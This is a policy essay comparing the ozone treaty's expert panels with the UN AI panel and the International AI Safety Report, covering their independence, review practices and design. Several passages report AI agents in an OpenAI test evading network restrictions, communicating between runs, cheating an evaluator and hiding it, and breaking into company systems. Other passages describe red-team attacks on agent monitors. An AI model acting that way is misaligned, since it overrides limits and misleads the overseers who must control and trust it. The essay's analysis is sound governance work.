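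In other industries, companies had less reason to take part once they had phased out ozone-depleting chemicals themselves. Andersen and colleagues report that organizations in developed countries then lost interest in sponsoring experts, which made the panel harder to staff. Some governments also refused to sponsor people whose skills the panel needed, while existing members stayed on after their skills had become less useful.

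Governments also had more to lose from individual findings. The panel's conclusion that the world could end CFC production by 2000 applied to everyone, but when it judged a request for methyl bromide, it was assessing the claims of one country's farmers. A government that disliked the result had an obvious reason to question who had chosen the experts. In the early years, UNEP allowed the panel's leaders to recruit members without relying on government nominations, and the leaders often chose the experts themselves. According to Gareau, both sides in the methyl bromide dispute used the committee's apparent lack of legitimacy as a political weapon.

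This dispute was still recent when the National Academies described the backlash against the panel in 2007, so it is a likely cause. But the parties also had ordinary reasons to want clear rules on conflicts of interest.

Governments have similar arguments about funding today. In July 2026, donor governments complained that the panel's estimate for the Multilateral Fund used permitted consumption, when actual consumption was lower. This was a reasonable technical point, but donors also had a financial interest in making it. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist". Several developing countries wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that 19 countries would soon ratify the treaty's HFC amendment.

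The parties can also avoid an awkward finding by not asking for it. In the panels' 2025 reports, reported emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 are between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes lower than atmospheric measurements imply. At the November 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted the panels to say more about a discrepancy in eastern China that began in about 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the passage, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The parties also did not agree to ask how emissions from chemical manufacturing could affect the ozone layer in future. Letting governments set the questions makes the answers relevant to them, but it also lets a few governments block a relevant question.

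### The panels in 2026

The science panel has kept to its timetable. According to NOAA, its authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June, and they met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary. The summary was due in September, in time for the parties' meeting in November, and the full report is due on 31 December. NOAA explains that, besides ozone trends and HFCs, the report covers how injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone. This newer question may give the assessment more to add than the National Academies expected in 2007.

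The technology panel, which relies on more than 150 volunteers, is also preparing its four-yearly assessment. In July 2026 its members told governments that they were struggling to pay for in-person meetings and keep up with a growing workload. They had proposed formally dividing the committee on medical and chemical uses, which has about 40 members and already works in two groups. They acknowledged that asking the committees to judge their own need for restructuring may have introduced bias.

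The parties postponed a decision on the panel's organization in 2025. In November 2026 they agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee and to hold some technical meetings in person less often, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The panel will present its next annual progress report online, and the working-group meeting of governments will last four days instead of five, as a trial. These changes, along with less frequent reports on foams and methyl bromide, should reduce the burden on volunteers. But shorter meetings may leave less time for the conversations between experts and delegates that have helped keep the panel's work relevant.

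The parties' greater control over appointments does not seem to have made the methyl bromide committee timid. In 2025 they reappointed both co-chairs whose terms were up, one for four years and the other for two. The following July the committee reported that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, but that its concentration in the air had stopped falling because traded goods were still being fumigated with it to kill pests, a use the treaty's limits do not cover. The committee said that effective and safer alternatives existed for this use too. India and Pakistan had increased their use considerably over the past decade, while China and New Zealand had cut theirs sharply.

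Halons are a similar case. The panel's experts helped end halon production in developed countries in 1994, but aircraft engines and cargo holds, the last major use, still depend on halon 1301. Andersen and colleagues blame large surpluses, which left airlines with little reason to change. In July 2026 the fire suppression committee estimated that supplies would run out in 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft now in production would need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years. The aviation industry is reluctant to commit to 2-BTP, a possible replacement, until it knows whether governments will restrict that chemical as a PFAS.

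In both cases the experts could still identify the problem and tell governments what was feasible. The parties used that advice to cut methyl bromide substantially, even though producers sat on the committee and the United States defended its growers. But the panel could not make companies develop substitutes they did not want to sell or adopt, and it could not stop a powerful government from obtaining exemptions. The early cycle, in which engineers solved problems and governments then tightened the limits, depended on companies that expected to gain from the solutions.

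## The first international AI assessments in practice

Two expert groups now write regular assessments of AI for governments around the world. Neither advises the parties to a treaty, so governments do not have to decide anything in response to their reports.

The older of the two produces the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to support this work in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate people to a panel that advises the authors, but the authors decide what the report says. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

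The UN AI panel is the newer body. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The members may add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The two bodies compare as follows:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
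| What does it cover? | General-purpose AI, such as the systems behind chatbots, and its risks | The opportunities, risks and impacts of all AI outside the military |
| Who writes it? | Independent experts under Bengio | 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years |
| What do governments do? | Nominate the advisory panel | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
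| Who approves the text? | The authors | The members |
| Where does it go? | To international AI summits | To the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting |

The resolution gives the UN AI panel no budget of its own. The UN secretary-general has to support it "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. By then governments will probably have seen only one full annual report, which the panel plans to finish for a meeting in May 2027.

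The two bodies overlap. Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites that year's safety report for some of its main points, including that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. It also cites the safety report for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on AI with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. When both bodies give the same warning, governments should not count it as two independent judgments.

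### What the July report answered

The UN AI panel chose its own subjects. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the members had together picked seven themes for their working groups, looking for what mattered most to policy decisions. The themes include AI science, economics, security, human rights and child safety. The founding resolution contains no specific question for the panel, but the members wrote at the end of their report that they were ready to take on tasks from governments.

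In its broad survey, the panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It finds that AI works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer, such as whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive.

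One table comes close to an options assessment. It compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from keeping it proprietary to developing it entirely in the open. The panel judges that outsiders have no control over a proprietary model, and that its developer has the most power to prevent misuse, though still not enough. A developer that lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can do almost nothing about misuse. The comparison would be very useful to a minister, but the panel does not estimate how much harm a limit on open models would prevent, or at what cost. By contrast, the ozone scientists of 1989 could tell governments how much chlorine each of five proposals would leave in the air.

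The UN AI panel could hardly have produced similar figures. Under the resolution, the panel synthesizes existing research, and it found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence of how well they work in practice.

When the co-chairs presented the report on 1 July, a reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should analyse new models before their release. The reporter noted that the US government had just restored two Anthropic models that it had earlier "taken away". Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's job and would make its work "very politicized", according to a UN transcript.

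That is a good reason not to recommend such a body, but it does not rule out comparing ways to set one up. If governments asked, the UN AI panel could explain what access to models the testers would need, how long tests would delay a release, and which dangers the tests would probably miss.

### The Geneva dialogue

Ressa told the same reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the first Global Dialogue was due to meet on 6 and 7 July. The resolution gives the dialogue a much more modest role. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups meet for up to two days to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The two co-chairs then draft a summary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

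Governments had five days before the meeting to study the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, whereas the ozone parties had allowed themselves two months for the Multilateral Fund estimate. Some delegates also had to rely on the executive summary in their own language, because the report's web page offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

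The panel may have had more effect in conversation, though this kind of influence is hard to trace. More than 30 of its 40 members planned to be in Geneva, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), so delegates from countries with few AI specialists could question them directly.

The second dialogue, in New York in 2027, will be a better test. Its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Researchers will be able to compare any agreed text with the panel's findings, as they can compare the 1990 London decision with the ozone panels' estimates.

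### The September brief

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with a much narrower subject. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

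The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. It concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or how soon one might happen. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments to consider.

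The brief gave timely advice about an event that governments had reason to care about. Diplomats had an early chance to use it two days later, when Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Still, the panel had again chosen the question itself, and issued the brief as an "advance unedited version".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the panel's choice of question in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had started with this incident and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly. They would have preferred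 the panel to concentrate on corporate liability. They also objected to language that attributes human motives to software, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group.

Some of this criticism is too strong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), presents neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief also discusses liability and explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. The critics are right, however, that the framing affects which remedies look natural. Readers who see an alignment problem will look for better training methods, while those who see negligence will look to the courts. The facts of the incident support both interpretations, and an assessment intended to be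 policy-neutral could compare them at similar length.

### Evidence and review

The panel worked fast. Its members first met in March 2026, gathered in Madrid for three days in April and held more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said they wrote the July report in about a month and a half. Members of each working group could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and a smaller group made urgent editorial decisions.

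The panel describes no review by outside experts. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult them later. Two rounds of IPCC review normally take at least 16 weeks, about as long as the panel had between its first meeting and publication. The report shows small signs of haste, such as listing one OECD study three times among its 386 references.

In their paper *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) looked for an account of how the panel chose its evidence and ranked its priorities, and found none. They argued that without one, readers cannot tell whether frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much space because the evidence warrants it or because prominent panel members study them. The five researchers, at Umeå University in Sweden, are not hostile to the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum,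 sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

They also noticed that the panel relies on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, for many of its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own products. This criticism is only partly fair, because the panel took its chart of test scores from Epoch AI, a research group, and cites METR on the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. But the panel itself says that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Outside review would not have solved that problem, since reviewers would have lacked the same data.

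The UN AI panel cites preprints, news stories and company blog posts as well as journal articles. The IPCC would not accept the blog posts. But an AI study can be out of date before a journal publishes it, so a panel that used only peer-reviewed work would often describe systems that people had stopped using. The ozone technology panel also used unpublished results, and compensated by having its members check each other's claims. The UN AI panel has not explained how it compensates for using such sources.

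The panel says its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the July report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Ressa described it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the panel to show the competing views.

The report does show some disagreements. For instance, it cites both a relative decline of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect. But it does not record how the 40 members divided on any question. A report can still be useful when it shows that its members were split, as the halon decision of 1990 showed.

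### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones that have shaped policy:

| Definition | Where do the system's objectives come from? | How does it describe autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | They are "human-defined" | People design systems to operate with varying levels of it |
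| OECD, 2023 | They are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | They are "explicit or implicit" | People design systems to operate with varying levels of it |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | It does not mention objectives | Systems have varying degrees of it |

The panel adds that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves people out. If lawmakers copy it, they may attribute harm to AI systems and overlook the companies that decided how to build and sell them. Salvaggio connects the wording to Bengio's concern about extreme risks, and argues that warnings about very powerful machines also advertise the companies that make them.

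The comparison is useful, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The OECD had already dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The panel was also describing a field "broadly speaking", whereas the EU law had to specify which products it covers. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. No finding in the panel's report seems to depend on the missing words.

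The dispute shows that a definition can contain a value judgment its authors did not intend. An outside reviewer from law or the social sciences might well have caught it before publication, and restoring a phrase about human design would have had no drawback for the panel.

### Choosing the members

The UN chose the panel's members through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The secretary-general recommended 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The first members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, including eight Africans and four people from Latin America and the Caribbean. By comparison, the ozone economics panel of 1989 had only two experts from developing countries.

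The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* describes members with backgrounds in universities, companies, campaign groups and government. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but appointed its members in February 2026 by a recorded vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US government regarded the panel as an overreach by the UN.

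Only two of the 119 votes were against, but one came from the United States, where companies develop many of the leading AI models. It was as if the largest producer of CFCs had rejected the ozone treaty's technology panel. The vote makes it easier for a US negotiator to dismiss a finding without disputing the evidence, much as US delegates at Katowice declined to welcome the 1.5°C report. It does not prove that US officials will ignore the findings, and two of the AI panel's members are American.

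### Independence from governments

Governments disagreed about how much distance the panel should keep from them. Tony Oweke negotiated over AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

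The richer countries largely prevailed. The General Assembly appoints the members and can hold discussions with the co-chairs, but governments do not approve the text, as they do for IPCC summaries. They also did not write rules of procedure. Oweke explains that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to work out the rules for selecting evidence, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements, and then apply them themselves.

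Oweke thinks that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can leave its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke took part in the negotiations on one side, so this is not a neutral account, but the July report gives some support to the worry about isolation. The panel kept full control of its text and produced a survey that did not address any particular decision.

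The two sides were arguing about government control of both the questions and the answers. Governments can control the questions without controlling the answers, as the ozone parties do, so a government could object to line-by-line approval and still want a way to put questions to the panel.

Losing this argument does not seem to have turned governments in the bloc against the panel. At the June briefing, Uruguay welcomed the panel's impartiality on its own behalf, then read a statement for the whole bloc congratulating the panel's members.

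### Ties to the UN, companies and donors

Governments also wanted to keep the panel at a distance from UN agencies, which compete for money and responsibility over AI. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and the people who help draft them answer to the panel on substance.

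Two passages in the July report nevertheless favour the UN. The panel writes that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pay for AI development. It also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. Neither is quite a recommendation, but an article in Tech Policy Press called the fund the panel's "proposed response" and argued that a country could build its own data centres and still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models. The panel did not compare the fund with other ways of sharing AI capacity, so a reader could easily take the passage as an endorsement.

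There was much wider agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet according to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Four people spread across seven broad themes are unlikely to check one another as the industry experts on the ozone technology panel did. They can still tell the panel how companies work, but their presence gives critics a reason to doubt the result.

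The main safeguard is disclosure. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations with the July report. The report named the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each had given or on what conditions. The researchers stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

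The issue became more serious on 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgement makes the report hard to dismiss as speculation, although a conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding.

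It is unclear which way such a conflict would have biased the brief. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, so a member who wanted to protect the company would have had little reason to publish it. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that accounts of startling machine behaviour help companies by making their models seem more powerful. With published declarations of interest, readers could at least have checked which members had ties to the companies' funders and whether those members had worked on the brief.

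## Which design features suit an AI assessment body

Governments could give the UN AI panel a more specific job, perhaps when they next review its terms of reference. Adopting some features of the ozone panels, such as a way for governments to ask a precise question, would need only a change of procedure. Others worked because companies already had legal limits to meet, and no treaty sets limits on AI that governments can tighten or loosen.

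### Who could ask a question now

A requested report is most useful to people who must decide something by a known date. The British government may soon be in that position. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the compact's four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

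That principle leaves open how much of a model the experts may examine and for how long. A technical panel could tell governments what different levels of access and lengths of time would achieve. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. A smaller group of governments could still request a report, but the group would have little power over the leading developers in those two countries.

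In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Somebody will have to work out what a competent audit involves. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, has asked who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though her firm sells this kind of service and she therefore has an interest in strict standards.

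The US government voted against the UN AI panel's members, so it is more likely to put such questions to an American body. The governments behind the Manchester Compact, and those negotiating "common understandings" at the 2027 Global Dialogue, are more likely to put them to the UN panel.

The UN panel has offered to take on tasks, but there is no rule on who may assign them or whether the panel must accept. The political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a partial remedy while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. A council of governments could request short reports on urgent topics, but the head of the relevant working group would decide whether to write them. The parties to the ozone treaty have more power because their panels must answer their requests.

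A duty to answer governments' questions would make the UN panel more relevant, if governments could ask them without a consensus. The ozone parties dropped a question about HFC-23 emissions in eastern China because a few delegations objected. If any ten governments could put a question to the UN panel, one or two could not block an awkward subject. The panel should also remain free to choose some subjects itself. No government had asked for its September brief on the OpenAI incident, and waiting for a request would have delayed it.

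### Comparing options without a measure like chlorine

The ozone scientists could compare packages of controls by adding up chlorine atoms. AI risks can't be totaled this way, because a model's usefulness to hackers can't sensibly be added to its effect on the job market. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University mentions a database that lists 1,600 AI risks.

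Fournier-Tombs wants the UN panel to measure risks the same way each year, because otherwise governments cannot tell whether their policies work. One of her models is the five-level system that the UN and its partners use to classify food shortages, where reaching a certain level can trigger intervention. Morse and colleagues likewise wanted a working group to agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds for judging it.

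Both ideas would help, but a single scale for all AI risk would hide too many value judgments. Someone would have to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one successful cyberattack. A panel can avoid most of these judgments by answering narrower questions. If governments want to know how to audit models, for example, the panel can compare methods by how many known faults each one finds. This doesn't show which faults matter most, but it gives governments a common basis for choosing between audit methods.

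### Small groups and fixed dates

The UN AI panel's 40 members cover seven very broad themes, or fewer than six people per theme if they were divided evenly. By contrast, in 2007 the ozone technology panel assigned 17 experts to a single question about HCFCs.

Morse and colleagues proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for development. These groups would be larger, but their subjects would be as broad as the panel's present themes. A temporary group for each question would be closer to the ozone model. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, describe a precedent in the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES, which forms and dissolves groups according to demand. They add that this flexibility made its work somewhat less consistent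 and less relevant to policy. A small permanent staff could limit that problem by keeping methods the same across groups. Morse and colleagues suggested, for much the same reason, that an established organization should help lead each group.

Technical work also costs money. METR, the independent evaluator whose investigation informed the September brief, said in a funding update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The UN AI panel has no budget of its own. It could probably afford a few meetings of 15 volunteers but not months of testing, so it would have to rely on organizations that already do such tests.

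A fixed delivery date is much easier to arrange. Morse and colleagues recommended timing the annual report for the Global Dialogue. In 2027 the UN panel could, without anyone's permission, give delegates two months to read the report beforehand, as the ozone parties do for funding estimates.

Delivering a report in time for a meeting helps only if governments have something to decide there, as the reception of the IPCC's timely 1.5°C report showed. A report on AI auditing would have a better chance of being used if governments had already agreed to adopt some audit standard at the meeting.

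### How much control governments should have

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be quick, technically deep and acceptable to every government. They proposed two reports:

- **A UN report**, which governments and scientists would write together in the manner of the IPCC, covering the benefits and risks of many kinds of AI over a cycle of several years.
- **An independent report**, which scientists would control and publish at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems.

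The independent report would continue the work of the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for it: the OECD, the International Science Council, and the network of government institutes that test AI. None was ideal. The OECD, for example, had the best record of producing technical reports every year but would have trouble including China as an equal.

Governments now have two reports, but scientists control both. The UN AI panel resembles an option that Pouget and colleagues advised against, a scientist-led process inside the UN. They feared that such a process could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

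Other writers favour a larger role for governments. Hughes argues from the IPCC's experience that those who must act on an assessment should help produce it and be accountable for using it. *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* claims more bluntly that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". Oweke points out that a meeting of all member governments sets the rules of procedure in both the IPCC and IPBES, whereas the UN AI panel writes its own.

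The ozone panels are a counterexample to the blunt claim, because their experts control the text and governments still use it. But those governments also choose the technology panel's members and questions, so the experts are hardly isolated from them. Hughes's principle is also awkward for AI. Developers would have to carry out most safety measures, so by this principle they should help write the assessment too, which almost every government wanted to prevent.

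Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 governments for three-year terms, with some seats for each region and a convention of including the leading AI countries. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts, who would write the annual report and include every credible position. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds vote to change the experts' wording, or to approve the whole report if it could not reach consensus.

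A council that did not need everyone's agreement would prevent much of what happened in Berlin in 2014, when a few governments had figures removed from an IPCC summary. A government that disliked a chart could attach a footnote but could not delete the chart on its own. The council would also work faster than the IPCC because it would not have to wait for consensus. Morse and colleagues based the idea partly on the bodies that govern civil aviation and nuclear energy, where smaller councils of governments oversee technical work.

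The voting rule has two weaknesses. If all 40 governments voted, 27 could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, whereas an IPCC summary must stay consistent with the scientists' chapters. Readers could at least compare the council's version with the working groups' reports, which would already be public. The same rule would let 14 governments block the entire report. It would be safer to let the experts publish the report either way, with the council's vote and footnotes attached.

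Another model is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments supply its data, commission its reports and review drafts, but do not approve the final versions. The General Assembly acknowledges each report in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Robert Trager, who contributed to both proposals, evidently saw a need for stronger government involvement in each.

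Their objection is convincing for a broad survey of AI but less so for a narrow report written on request. UNSCEAR is the closest of these models to the ozone panels. The panels have advised governments on fast-changing technology and some of its costs without needing approval for their text.

### One body or two

The ozone treaty separates the science of the atmosphere from the assessment of technology. A similar division for AI would have one body assess what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, and another assess what developers and users could do about that harm, how soon and at what cost. Pouget and colleagues proposed a different division, in which each report would cover the science of its own subject.

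The main argument for separating them is that they need different people and different kinds of checking. Academics can review published research on AI and employment, but they are less likely to know how long it takes to install a monitoring system at a large company. Parson made a similar criticism of the IPCC's work on mitigation. Separation could also stop a dispute over the cost of a safety measure from discrediting the findings about risk.

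However, an independent science body would be harder to create for AI than it was for ozone. Atmospheric scientists could measure CFCs in the air without asking the companies that made them. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they need the company's help to observe an unreleased one or how it was trained. Both AI bodies would therefore depend on the same few developers for some of their most important evidence.

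A second permanent body would also need members, money and another negotiation over its independence. For now, it would be simpler for the UN panel to continue its survey and set up temporary groups to answer technical questions. These groups would need the route to outside experts that Bengio has suggested.

### Would companies share what they know?

Parson's conditions for cooperation were focused problems, experts with differing interests, and modest stakes in any single finding. AI meets them only in part.

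Some safety problems are suitably focused. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Companies could benefit from comparing their defences, and they would know which engineers to send.

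It is harder to find experts whose interests differ on the question being assessed. A developer that keeps its models closed and one that lets anyone download them would challenge each other's claims about open release. But both might prefer outside auditors to see as little as possible. A group assessing audits would therefore also need people from audit firms, insurers, and businesses that lose money when a model fails.

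AI developers' business customers are the nearest equivalent to the companies that used CFCs, but they can check less. A foam manufacturer could test a substitute in its own factory, whereas a bank can test an AI model's answers but cannot see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found.

AI is least likely to meet the condition about stakes. An electronics firm could explain how it had stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs, because it made its money from electronics. An AI developer that explains how it trains its models may give away its main advantage. Monitoring, cybersecurity and incident reporting are therefore better subjects for an assessment body than training methods.

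The White House accord gives AI developers a weaker version of the incentive that the 1987 cuts gave companies using CFCs. All six signatories have promised to hire auditors, and they might prefer a common standard to negotiating separately. But the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), so a company that dislikes the standard can ignore it.

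Morse and colleagues proposed an expert committee that would exclude anyone currently working for a company or a government. Each working group could have at most three members with ties to industry or campaign groups. Companies would otherwise give their views through an advisory council that met at least three times a year. These rules would limit the kind of pressure that methyl bromide producers put on their committee, but they would also rule out most of the mutual checking that worked for ozone. The three members could still do some checking if, say, one came from a developer, one from an audit firm and one from a large customer.

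### What METR could not publish

The best recent evidence of what companies will share is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

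METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. One index of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

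Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list in general terms what was missing. But METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

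Inside access was still valuable. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A panel that relied on the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

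Neither the IPCC's rules nor the ozone technology panel's method deals well with such evidence. IPCC authors would have to leave it out, because reviewers could not obtain it. The ozone panel's mutual checking would also fail, because it would rely on engineers at other companies, and Anthropic removed the evidence to keep it from them.

Companies seem more willing to share evidence when it has less commercial value. In early 2026 four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

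Pouget and colleagues proposed this kind of trusted intermediary in 2024. It could collect sensitive data from several companies, then combine the results or remove names before passing them on. METR and government testers are both candidates. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was preparing to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and had already renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An article in Tech Policy Press suggests linking the international network of such government institutes to the UN AI panel.

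An intermediary can do some of the checking that rivals did for ozone. Someone who has seen how four companies monitor their agents will notice if one of them describes an ordinary precaution as impossible. But readers then have to trust the intermediary, which also becomes a target for spies and hackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

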